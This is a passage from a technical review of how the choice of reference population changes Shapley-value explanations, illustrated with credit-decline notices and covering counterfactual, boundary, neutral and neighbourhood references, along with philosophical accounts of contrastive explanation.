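| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account 30 or more days past due | – | 54% | 100% |
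| Average number of accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | – | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution to late payments | – | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution to age of credit file | – | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Attribution to recent applications | – | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Attribution to instalment debt | – | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Attribution to public records | – | −0.13 | 0.00 |
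| Total gap | – | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Late payments are the main reason for the decline when the applicant is compared with the random references. Those references use as much of their credit limits as the applicant does, on average, so revolving credit hardly distinguishes them from the applicant. Revolving credit becomes the main reason when the applicant is compared with the similar references, who have all paid late too, so late payments distinguish them less.

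The similar references use less of their credit because someone who has paid late can reach a passing score only by doing better on something else. Both sets of references come from the same narrow band of scores, so the total gap is almost the same. If the references match the applicant more closely on late payments, more of that gap has to be attributed to other factors.

With the random references, the lender's notice would list late payments and the age of the credit file, the only two factors that count against the applicant. With the similar references, the lender would list revolving credit first and late payments second. The age of the file would be a strange reason to give this applicant, whose oldest account is more than 24 years old. It appears because Sudjianto and Burakov built an interaction into the simulation in which a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of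 their credit. They warn against reading this interaction as a fact about lending.

This applicant was chosen because the change was unusually large. The main factor differed between the two reference sets for 32 percent of all declined applicants. The most common change, from late payments to revolving credit, occurred for 11 percent, and the reverse change occurred for another 5 percent.

Errors in the model mattered much less than the choice of references. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew the true formula for risk and could calculate its attributions against the same references. The true formula and the fitted model gave the same main factor for 93 percent of applicants. Fitting the model with other software left the main factor unchanged for at least 94 percent. A lender that validates its model but accepts the default references may be checking the smaller source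 of disagreement.

The 32 percent figure may not hold in real lending, because the researchers designed the simulation to bring out effects that depend on the rest of a person's record. They also analysed 9,443 real credit records, using their own approval rule, but they do not report how often the choice between random and similar references changed the main factor. The just-passing band contained only 45 to 76 records, and they used 30 of them for each applicant. With so few to choose from, even the most similar references may not be very similar to the applicant.

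In the same paper, Sudjianto and Burakov also calculate how much the log-odds of default rise when we learn about one factor and already know everything else in the record. If the risk goes from 10 to 20 percent, for instance, the odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, and the log-odds rise by $\ln 2.25 = 0.81$. For this applicant the rise is 2.01 for late payments and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both are bad signs. Comparing the applicant with random references hides the revolving credit problem, and comparing with similar references reduces the contribution of late payments. The researchers do not offer these figures as reasons for a notice, because a notice has to explain the score, but the figures make it hard to defend a list of reasons that leaves out either factor.

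A reference group drawn from a lender's existing customers depends on the earlier policy that approved them. If that policy screened out heavy users of credit, a new applicant's use of credit looks worse by comparison. In their simulation, the earlier policy accepted 69 percent of applicants. When the researchers recalculated the evidence figures using only accepted accounts, the figures for people the new model declined rose by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments. They did not change for the age of the file or for instalment debt, which the earlier policy had ignored. These figures are not Shapley attributions, but Shapley attributions that used the same customers as the reference would also depend on the earlier policy.

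### What the purpose of the notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues ask which features of the Wells Fargo procedure a lender can justify for this use. They find that what the notice explains, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves all favour a reference applicant close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender denied the application rather than approving it. The first method in the Bureau's comment uses applicants who barely passed. One purpose of the notice is to educate applicants, who need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the 75th-percentile record in its worked example is much further from that standard.

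The argument from the rules is weaker than the other two because the law permits a reference near the boundary but does not favour it. The same comment equally allows comparison with all applicants. The argument from purpose is better, as the first loan applicant shows. This person's debt ratio is five points worse than that of people who just passed, but it is better than the average for all applicants, so a lender that compares the applicant with everyone would leave the debt ratio out.

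Sudjianto and Burakov's two sets of references come from the same band near the boundary, so closeness to the boundary does not decide between them. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference that lies on the boundary in the direction of the applicant, which favours the set of similar references. But matching references too closely to the applicant would remove real reasons for the decline. If a reference has exactly the applicant's late payments, late payments get an attribution of zero, however much they lowered the score. Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, and FinRegLab notes that this applies even to things an applicant cannot currently change, such as a past bankruptcy. A lender that uses similar references therefore needs to check that the matching has not hidden the applicant's worst problem.

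Shanklin and colleagues leave open the separate question of how to rank factors that interact. They imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally between the first two factors, giving each 2. A lender that lists two reasons would then name late payments and inquiries.

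But correcting the use of credit alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for use of credit, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it. Listing four reasons would avoid the problem here, but in a model with dozens of factors, the factor ranked fifth could be left out in the same way.

The answer also depends on the reference. Shanklin and colleagues treat the choice of reference as a separate matter and assume one with none of the four problems. If the reference instead has a short credit history but uses little credit, the borrower and the reference match on credit history, so use of credit receives the whole 4 and becomes the main reason.

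Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, instead of by the Shapley method, can omit factors that hurt the applicant. Suppose a model applies the same penalty to an applicant who has late payments, a bankruptcy or both, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor appears to have no effect and neither would be listed. The Shapley method would assign half the penalty to each.

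## Can the reference be derived from the model's own decision?

A lender has to run its scorecard to find out which applicants barely passed, so the references in that comparison already depend on the model. Several researchers have gone further and proposed rules that compute the references from the model's output, so that nobody has to choose a population by hand.

### The nearest people who got the other decision

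A counterfactual is a plausible input that is close to the explained case but receives the other decision, such as the same applicant with a higher income and an approved loan. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Emanuele Albini and three colleagues at J.P. Morgan use a set of counterfactuals as the references. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, has three steps:

1. Find a set of counterfactuals for the explained case.
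2. Calculate random-baseline Shapley attributions with that set as the reference population.
3. For each feature, record whether the counterfactuals' average is above or below the explained case's value. This "derived trend" is the direction in which to change the feature.

The third step is necessary because an attribution doesn't show which way a feature's value would have to change to raise the score. Two applicants can lose the same number of points on a feature, one because the value is too low and the other because it is too high.

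The first step can use any method of finding counterfactuals, including methods that alter the explained case. In their experiments, Albini and colleagues instead used real records, taking the 100 nearest training records with the other decision for each case. They measured distance by how many percentiles apart two records were on each feature.

Suppose the two approved applicants most like our declined applicant ($60,000, 35 percent, four years) are these:

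- an income of $74,000, a debt ratio of 32 percent and four years of credit history
- an income of $62,000, a debt ratio of 24 percent and six years of credit history

These two people both score exactly 50. The attributions against them average −8 for income, −7 for the debt ratio and −2 for credit history, which add up to the 17 points separating the applicant from 50. Credit history was the main reason against the just-passing applicants as a group, at −12, but it hardly matters here because these two people also had short histories and passed because of their income or their low debts. Using them as the reference changes the question from what separates the applicant from people who just passed to what separates the applicant from similar people who passed.

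### Scoring an explanation by the cost of following it

To test the method, Albini and colleagues defined a score called "counterfactual-ability". They imagine a person who reads the explanation and changes only the few features that count most against them, each in the recommended direction. The person moves these features in fixed proportions until the model's decision changes. The score is higher when the total distance moved, measured in percentiles, is smaller.

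This simulation covered up to 4,000 unfavourable decisions from each of three datasets. The strongest competitor drew its references from all training records with the other decision, whether or not they resembled the case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to an easier change, minus the percentage in which it led to a harder one.

| Features the person may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
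|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club loans | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP usually did better, but on both credit datasets it did worse for a person who changes only one feature. The results also depend on the number of neighbours. With one neighbour instead of 100, the home equity score for five features fell from 6.4 to −31.7. With 1,000 neighbours, the wine score for five features fell from 9.7 to −37.0. The best number was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

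The comparison varied both the attributions and the directions. Counterfactual SHAP took its directions from each person's own counterfactuals, while the competitors used the overall correlation between each feature and the outcome. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better directions rather than better attributions. The people are also simulated, so the score's relevance to real applicants depends on whether they would act this way.

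### One record on the decision boundary

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) uses a single artificial record as the reference. The method starts from the output at which the decision changes, called the neutrality value. For our lender this is 50.

Many combinations of income, debt and credit history score 50. To choose one, Izzo and colleagues start with every feature at its least favourable value and improve them all together, percentile by percentile, until the output reaches the neutrality value. They call the result "fair" because every feature is at an equally favourable percentile. If the output changes continuously along the way, it must pass through the neutrality value somewhere between the worst record and the best.

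Suppose the lender's score reaches 50 at the 70th percentile, with an income of $62,000, a debt ratio of 32 percent and ten years of credit history. The declined applicant's attributions are then −2 for income, −3 for debt ratio and −12 for credit history. They still add up to −17, as they did with the two counterfactuals, but credit history is now by far the main reason instead of the least important one.

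The artificial record may resemble nobody, since few people are equally strong on everything. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and this record is neutral only in the output the model gives it. The search also works only if the model's output always rises or always falls as each feature increases. For a neural network with several layers, Izzo and colleagues have to break the network into single-layer pieces and find references for each, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

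They tested the idea on 100 artificial datasets and on records of credit card clients. When they removed features in order of importance, the model's confidence fell steadily to zero on both kinds of data only with their reference. That endpoint is expected, because they had placed the reference where the model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. In a second test, they retrained the model without each case's most important features. They judge their boundary record and references from the whole population about equally good at ranking features, because the boundary record did best on the credit data and the population references did best on the artificial data.

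### Real records with an average prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, objects that a single artificial record can lie far from any real data. His references are real records whose predictions are close to the model's average prediction, $f_0$. In symbols, the reference population is

$$Q_N = P(X \mid f(X) = f_0), \qquad f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

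Few records have exactly this prediction, so the software sorts the training records by prediction and takes a window of fixed size, such as the 100 records with predictions nearest to $f_0$. It then slides this window up or down until the average prediction is as close to $f_0$ as possible. The analyst should report any remaining gap.

Ordinary SHAP also explains the difference from the average prediction, but its individual references can have predictions far from that average. In the bicycle example, some references had predictions of 28 rentals and others 375. Hentschel would keep only hours with predictions near 151.

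His first test uses the model $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where the features are independent and both average zero. The average prediction is 2, but the average record has a prediction of only 1. He calculated attributions for a million cases and averaged them:

| References | Their average prediction | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average record | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
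| One artificial neutral record | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| 100 random records | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 100 simulated neutral records | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| 101 real neutral records | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The last two rows nearly agree, so the window selected the kind of records it was meant to select, but it is less clear that they are the right references. Both attributions would average exactly zero with the whole population as references, whereas with the neutral records they average +0.62 for $x_1$ and −0.56 for $x_2$. The averages differ because a record with an ordinary $x_1$ needs a high $x_2$ to reach a prediction of 2, so the neutral records have a higher $x_2$ than the population as a whole. Hentschel regards this as structure that is lost when averaging over the whole population. But both populations have an average prediction of 2, so wanting to explain a difference from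 the average is not a reason to choose one over the other.

The second test uses a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and Hentschel looks for images whose scores are all close to their averages. The scores of his 100 references averaged 0.16 from the neutral point on a standardised scale, against 0.27 for 100 random images and 2.13 for a black image. This is expected, because his procedure minimises that distance. Explanations based on repeated random draws shared only about 92 percent of the ten most important pixels. His references gave identical results every time, as any fixed list of images would.

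Some models have no neutral records. The moving company's hiring model returns only 0 or 1, and its average is 0.5, so no applicant scores near the average. The lender has neutral applicants, but they score about 26 and would all be refused, which makes them poor references for explaining a refusal. For such questions, Hentschel offers a variant that centres the window on the decision boundary, which for the lender would select applicants scoring just above and just below 50.

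Lu (2025) makes a related proposal for text in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*. A replacement word may itself push the prediction one way, so Lu gives more weight to replacements that leave the model uncertain when they are its only input. This improved results on standard tests on five text datasets. But in the published algorithm, the weight multiplies only the prediction without the original word. With a weight of 0.9, a word that doesn't change a prediction of 0.8 therefore still gets an attribution of 0.8 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.08.

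### Equal totals with different splits

The references' average prediction determines only the sum of the attributions. For example, the model $f = x_1 x_2$ predicts 4 for the case (2, 2). Against the single reference (0, 0), changing either feature alone has no effect on the prediction, so the attributions are (2, 2).

Another reference population contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in equal parts. Their predictions are −1 and 1, so the average prediction is again 0 and the total to explain is still 4.

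| Reference | Prediction | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average** | 0 | 3 | 1 |

For the first row, changing $x_1$ first raises the output by 3, from −1 to 2, and changing it second raises the output by 6, from −2 to 4. The average increase is 4.5.

Requiring every reference to be neutral does not determine how the attribution is split either. The references (0, 2) and (2, 0) both have a prediction of 0. Each differs from the case in one feature, so the first gives the attribution (4, 0) and the second gives (0, 4). Sarpong and Commey use a similar pair of references to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong.

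Reference sets with the same average prediction can give different attributions, because that average determines the payoff only when no feature comes from the explained case. When some features come from the case and the rest from the references, the payoff depends on the references' actual values. Hentschel acknowledges this. His rule weights the neutral records by how often they occur in the data, so a lender that used last year's applicants instead of this year's could get different attributions with the same total.

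### References from the neighbourhood

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, choose references for their similarity to the case, whatever the model decides about them. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives each reference the weight

$$\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$$

where $D$ is its distance from the explained case and $\sigma$, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The question becomes why the prediction differs from the predictions for similar cases.

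In one example, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain a model's prediction of daily bicycle rentals for a hot day, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median day is 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution. With a small bandwidth, the references are other hot days and the attribution is negative. To support this reversal, they report that temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 over all days but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. The second correlation is close to zero, and a correlation in the data is only indirect evidence about the model, so the reversal is plausible but not proven.

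Nearby references also make composites more realistic. Suppose all real records lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Mixing the case (1, 0) with the reference (0, 1) produces (1, 1) and (0, 0), both well off the circle. Mixing it with a close neighbour produces points near the circle. More realistic composites can make it harder for a developer to hide discrimination. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone on realistic records and used an irrelevant feature on anything that looked artificial. Race had a larger share of the attributions under Neighbourhood SHAP than under Kernel SHAP, and the irrelevant feature had no effect.

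Their formula measures distance only on the absent features, so the weights change as features join the set, and a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and each mismatched feature halves a record's weight. For the case (1, 1), the weighted average prediction is 0.8 when both features are absent. When only $x_2$ is present, (0, 0) has one mismatch instead of two, and the average drops to 0.67. As a result, $x_2$ gets an attribution of −0.07. Measuring the distance once, on all features, would avoid this.

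*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) applies the same idea to unusual electricity use. It selects similar records by weighted cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between features and ignores their overall size. A record with exactly twice the values of another counts as a perfect match, which could be a problem when the anomaly is doubled electricity use.

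Some composites are impossible no matter how similar the references are. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares suspicious network traffic with harmless traffic. Its method repairs composites that fail a set of validity checks, and Kernel SHAP then runs the model on the repaired versions. If swapping one feature triggers a repair to another, the first feature's attribution includes the effect of the repair.

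### Matching a whole group at once

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) starts with a group of cases and a set of counterfactuals, which may be unpaired. Its framework, COLA, uses optimal transport to find the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between paired records. COLA then calculates each case's attributions against its matched references, uses those attributions to decide which features to change, and copies the new values from the references.

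You and colleagues tested COLA on four datasets with 12 kinds of model and five ways of generating counterfactuals. COLA achieved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26 to 45 percent of the feature changes. None of the other reference choices they compared achieved the full effect. This is good evidence that matching helps find short lists of changes, but the experiments do not test whether the attributions explain the original decision well. On a small problem where they could calculate the best answer, COLA came close to it with one generator but fell short of it with another, and they say that finding the best matching is still an open problem.

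Because the matching is collective, one person's explanation can depend on who else is in the group. Suppose two declined applicants earn $50,000 and $60,000, and the references earn $65,000 and $90,000. The pairing with the smallest total squared distance matches the lower earner with $65,000 and the higher earner with $90,000. The applicant earning $60,000 gets −30 for income, even though one reference earns only $5,000 more.

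### When everyone has different references

References tailored to each person make explanations hard to compare. Suppose a second declined applicant also earns $60,000, with a debt ratio of 50 percent and 15 years of credit history, and scores 40. Suppose the most similar approved applicants average $58,000, 38 percent and 15 years. Income then gets an attribution of +2, although it got −8 for the first applicant, who earns the same and is scored by the same formula.

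Both figures are correct, but an auditor who averaged such attributions over many applicants would be mixing different comparisons. A lender that adds two models together also cannot add their Counterfactual SHAP attributions, because each model has its own counterfactuals. Albini and colleagues accept this as a consequence of tailoring the comparison. Hentschel avoids it by using one set of references for everybody, but those references may be very unlike the person receiving the explanation.

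### Attribution and advice

An attribution divides a difference that already exists, while advice has to identify a change that would work and that the person can make. Counterfactual SHAP gives a direction for each feature, so a reader could easily mistake it for advice.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $80,000 or has a debt ratio of at most 10 percent. It refuses an applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt ratio of 30 percent. Half the references match the applicant except for an income of $80,000, and the other half match except for a debt ratio of 10 percent. Income and debt each receive half the attribution for the refusal, and the derived trends point toward raising income and lowering debt. If the applicant went halfway on both, to $70,000 and 20 percent, the lender would still refuse, although reaching either $80,000 or 10 percent would have been enough.

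*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) explains the move from a case to its counterfactual instead of the original prediction. Belahcen and Mussard object that the Shapley value splits a joint effect equally, however that effect builds up during the move. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$ and a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves $f$ at 0, so each feature gets 1/2. They instead divide each change into many small steps and treat every step as a player. As the steps shrink, $x_1$ gets 1/3 and $x_2$ gets 2/3. On a German credit dataset, their method changed the order of the features for 12.3 percent of cases.

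The new split makes most sense for features a person can change gradually, and less for a yes-or-no feature such as having a checking account, where the method has to use made-up intermediate values. Belahcen and Mussard also note that one case can have many counterfactuals that are about equally distant but change different features, so the explanation depends on which one the software finds.

These methods also don't account for how hard a change is. Counterfactual-ability treats a ten-percentile change in credit history the same as a ten-percentile change in debt, although only time can lengthen a credit history. It also assumes that changing one feature doesn't change the others, but a person who takes a second job to raise their income may also pay off debts. You et al. warn against reading their attributions as causal effects, and their software lets users mark features that cannot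 change.

### What somebody still has to choose

Each rule replaces the choice of a population with other choices:

| Rule | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual SHAP | The references received the other decision | How to find them, how many to use, how to measure distance |
| Boundary record | The reference scores exactly the pass mark | Which of the many such records to use |
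| Neutral records | Each reference has about the average prediction | The dataset, the width of the window, the scale of the output |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | The references resemble the case | The bandwidth and the distance |
| COLA | The pairing has the lowest total cost | The counterfactuals, the cost and the group |

Which records count as neutral depends on the scale of the model's output. Suppose a model gives half its cases a probability of 0.02 and half a probability of 0.5. The average probability is 0.26, but if the analyst averages the log-odds and converts the result back, the neutral probability is 0.125.

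Some of the remaining choices are less arbitrary than the original one. The lender's policy fixes the pass mark, so anyone explaining a refusal has good reason to use references near 50, but nothing comparable fixes the bandwidth. At a very large bandwidth, Neighbourhood SHAP becomes ordinary SHAP. As the bandwidth approaches zero, every attribution shrinks to zero, because the case is compared only with itself. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which shows readers where an attribution changes sign.

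Tuning a reference automatically still requires someone to choose a target. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns its reference values by minimising a penalty, and offers two to choose from. Test scores may not determine which reference to use either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical systems, compared an all-zero reference with one that replaces each input by its own average. The two scored similarly for faithfulness to the model, but the paper warns that attribution maps made with different references need not be correlated.

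## Which comparison serves the person who asks?

Rules that compute references from a model's output produce the same references for a given case, whether the declined applicant, the lender's manager or a regulator asks for the explanation. Many philosophers and psychologists would object that these people may be asking different questions. Someone who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind, and a useful answer has to address it.

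### Four accounts of "why this rather than that?"

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen divides a why-question into three parts: the fact to explain, a contrast class containing that fact and its alternatives, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. For example, someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it and not somebody else, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of doing something else with it, and each of these questions needs its own answer.

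For the declined loan, the contrast class contains refusal and approval. The lender would also refuse the average applicant, who scores 26, so that applicant is not an example of approval. Approved applicants are suitable references, but the contrast class gives no reason to choose one over another. The relevance relation affects which attributions matter to the person asking. A regulator may want every factor that counted against the applicant, while the applicant may want only those that can change.

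Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) sets a stricter condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. In a standard example, Jones developed paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Smith did not, because only Jones had syphilis. This is a good answer even though most people with syphilis never develop paresis. If Smith had also had syphilis, Jones's syphilis would not explain the difference.

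Baseline Shapley partly meets this condition, because it gives zero to any feature on which the two records agree. Lipton adds that a contrastive question makes most sense when the two histories are largely alike, so that the differences stand out. This is a reason to compare the declined applicant with approved applicants who have similar records.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, notes that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it, possibly because the spark is a change and the oxygen is a standing condition. On the contrastive view, the spark explains the fire because oxygen was also present on the days when nothing burned. In a laboratory where sparks fly all day and the staff keep oxygen out, an oxygen leak would explain a fire.

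Germund Hesslow's *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) treats what needs explaining as a difference in some property between an object and a reference class. Here the property is refusal, so the reference class has to consist of approved applicants. The right class also depends on the asker's interests. An applicant who wants to know what kept them from qualifying would do best with a comparison to applicants who only just qualified. A manager who wants to know how the lender's borrowers differ from the people it turns away could use all approved applicants.

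The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argue in *Norm Theory* (1986) that people often work out what was normal only after an event, by recalling similar events and imagining alternatives. Someone who asks why an event happened found it surprising by that standard. Suppose the lender approved the same applicant a year ago with a score of 51, based on the same income, a debt ratio of 15 percent and three years of credit history. The applicant will probably compare today's refusal with that approval, so the natural reference is their own earlier record.

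None of these four accounts deals with Shapley values, so the references in this table are extrapolations:

| Account | Reference for the declined loan | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Fraassen | approved applicants | −10 | −10 | −12 |
| Lipton | the two most similar approved applicants | −8 | −7 | −2 |
| Hesslow | just-passing applicants | −2 | −5 | −12 |
| Kahneman and Miller | the applicant's own record from last year | 0 | −20 | +2 |

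All four rule out the average applicant as the reference for a surprising refusal, but the main reason differs among them. Credit history is the main reason in two rows and nearly irrelevant in a third. In the last row it counts in the applicant's favour because it is a year longer than it was.

The question "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" compares two outcomes for one person, only one of which can happen. If the applicant instead asks "Why did the lender refuse me rather than my neighbour?", the comparison is between two people, and the lender could have refused both. A Shapley reference is a second record, so it directly suits the question about the neighbour. To answer the question about approval, someone must first decide which approved record should stand in for the applicant.

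Some philosophers, including Dennis Temple and David-Hillel Ruben, deny that contrast plays any special role. They tried to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones, so that "why P rather than Q?" becomes "why P and not Q?". "The lender refused and did not approve" means no more than "the lender refused", so on this view the foil adds nothing. A complete answer would be the formula, the pass mark and the applicant's record, which the lender in the example could easily give in full. With a model made of thousands of decision trees, somebody has to select from the complete answer, and a comparison helps them do so.

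Tim Miller brought this literature to AI researchers in his 2019 survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He concluded that people ask for and give explanations in the form "why P rather than Q?". The foil, Q, shows what the asker had expected, and so what they do not know. Citing a few differences is also easier than recounting everything that led to an event. But people often leave the foil unsaid, which is a problem for software that has to choose a reference.

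### The average that nobody expected

Elizabeth Kumar and three colleagues apply Miller's conclusion to Shapley attributions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. When the foil is the average prediction, it may be a value that no possible case receives. Nobody who understood the situation would then have expected that value, even though statisticians call it the "expected value".

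The moving company's hiring model shows the problem. Its average output is 0.5, but each applicant either gets an offer or doesn't, so no applicant could be surprised that their result differs from the average.

The objection is weaker for the lender, because real applicants score about 26, although the lender refuses them too. An average can even be a sensible foil. If a clinic tells a patient that their risk of a disease is 30 percent and the average is 10 percent, the patient may well ask what accounts for the extra 20 points, even if no patient has a risk of exactly 10 percent. Whether anyone expected the average depends on the person and the model, and an average that is irrelevant to the person's question is often a bigger problem than one that is impossible.

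Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging is a sensible way to summarise many comparisons, because people find some contrasts more meaningful than others. Their example, taken from Miller's survey, is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Miller holds that the temperature is a better explanation than either mutation when we compare a long-winged beetle with a normal-winged one, because neither mutation was necessary by itself. A Shapley attribution would divide the credit among all three.

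In this example, the division of credit depends on the reference, so naming the comparison settles it. Suppose the long-winged beetle has both mutations. If the reference beetle has neither mutation and grew up at another temperature, temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. If the reference beetle has both mutations but grew up at another temperature, temperature gets all the credit.

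### Comparing a B+ with an A−

Merrick and Taly recommend that the person who wants the explanation choose the references deliberately and make sure they are relevant to the case. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with every essay in the pool. The pool would include essays with a C or a D, so comparing with all of it might mostly show what the student did well.

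They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers on the lending platform Lending Club will default. The model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28. They assumed that the lender accepts the safest 15 percent of applications, so it would reject this one. Positive attributions raise the predicted risk.

| References | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
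|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts are the main factor in both rows. But someone who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the rejection. Comparing with accepted applications instead adds 0.09 to the gap, and 0.07 of that is attributed to those three features. The confidence intervals extend at most 0.0007 either side, so sampling error cannot explain the change.

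This repairs the foil, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the attribution still does not tell people how to get a better result. An attribution averages a feature's effect over many composites, and only one of those effects is what would happen if the person changed that feature and nothing else. Their example is a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone at $x = 1$ gets a prediction of 2, the average prediction is 0, and the attribution is +2. This person has an above-average $x$ and a positive attribution, so they might try to raise $x$ further. That would lower the prediction, which is already at its maximum. Choosing an explicit reference does not help, because the attribution against a person at $x = 0$, whose prediction is 1, is +1 and contains no information about what happens above $x = 1$.

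The advice also assumes that the asker can say what they expected. A student with a B+ may have hoped for an A, or may have seen a friend get an A− for what looked like the same essay. In the second case, the friend's essay would be a better reference than the whole A− group. A teacher who chooses the references can also pick a group that makes the grade look fair.

### Choosing the reference by what the asker will do with it

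Watson ties the choice of reference to the asker's goals and beliefs in a method he calls rational Shapley values. He borrows the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person gives each outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how much they want it) and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The method works like this:

1. The asker names the outcome they want to compare with, such as approval.
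2. They name any features that the references should share with them, such as marital status. These features then drop out of the explanation.
3. They or the analyst decide how the other features may vary. Watson allows the random-baseline, conditional and causal versions. These three choices define a set of possible references, which he calls a "relevant subspace". The asker can propose several.
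4. The asker lists the actions they are considering and gives a utility to each combination of action and outcome.
5. For each subspace, the software draws references and calculates attributions, and the asker revises their beliefs about what each action would achieve.
6. The asker keeps the subspace in which the best action has the highest expected utility:

$$\max_a \sum_h p(h \mid \phi)\, u(a, h)$$

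Here $a$ is an action, $h$ an outcome, $u$ the utility and $p(h \mid \phi)$ the asker's probability for the outcome after seeing the attributions $\phi$. Few people could write down all these numbers, so Watson also lets askers simply rank the explanations.

One of his examples is Ruth, who wants a loan to buy a house. The model, fitted to German credit data, gives her a 0.73 chance of being a good borrower, but the lender requires 0.74. The average prediction is 0.70, so ordinary SHAP would explain why Ruth scored slightly above average, which doesn't help her get the loan.

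Ruth could save more, borrow less or repay sooner. She gives approval a utility of 2 if she gets it by changing the loan and 1 if she has to save first, since saving takes time. If the lender still refuses her, the utilities are −1 and −2 respectively. So she is indifferent between a smaller loan and a shorter one until she sees the explanation.

Watson compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The attributions, in log-odds of success, are +0.128 for her job, +0.061 for the amount, +0.013 for savings, −0.115 for the duration and −0.168 for age. Gender and marital status get zero. Her loan would last about twice as long as the average loan in that group, so Watson advises her to shorten it. The loan is larger than average, but its size counts slightly in her favour. If a shorter loan is too hard to repay, she can compare herself instead with successful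 applicants who had longer loans.

Ruth needs only about 0.05 more in log-odds to reach 0.74, so shortening the loan could well be enough. But Watson does not mention that age has the largest attribution, and Ruth, who is 26, cannot change her age. The method was supposed to keep such features out of the explanation. If every reference had been her age, age would have received zero, so the references evidently did not match her on it.

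The rule for choosing between subspaces raises a more basic worry. If Ruth thinks a shorter loan has a probability $p$ of success, its expected utility is $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. An explanation that persuades her that $p$ is 0.8 scores 1.4, and one that leaves her at 0.5 scores 0.5. The rule selects the more encouraging explanation whether or not the lender would approve the loan. It is reasonable to ask which comparison would help before seeing the results, but not to pick the one with the most promising results.

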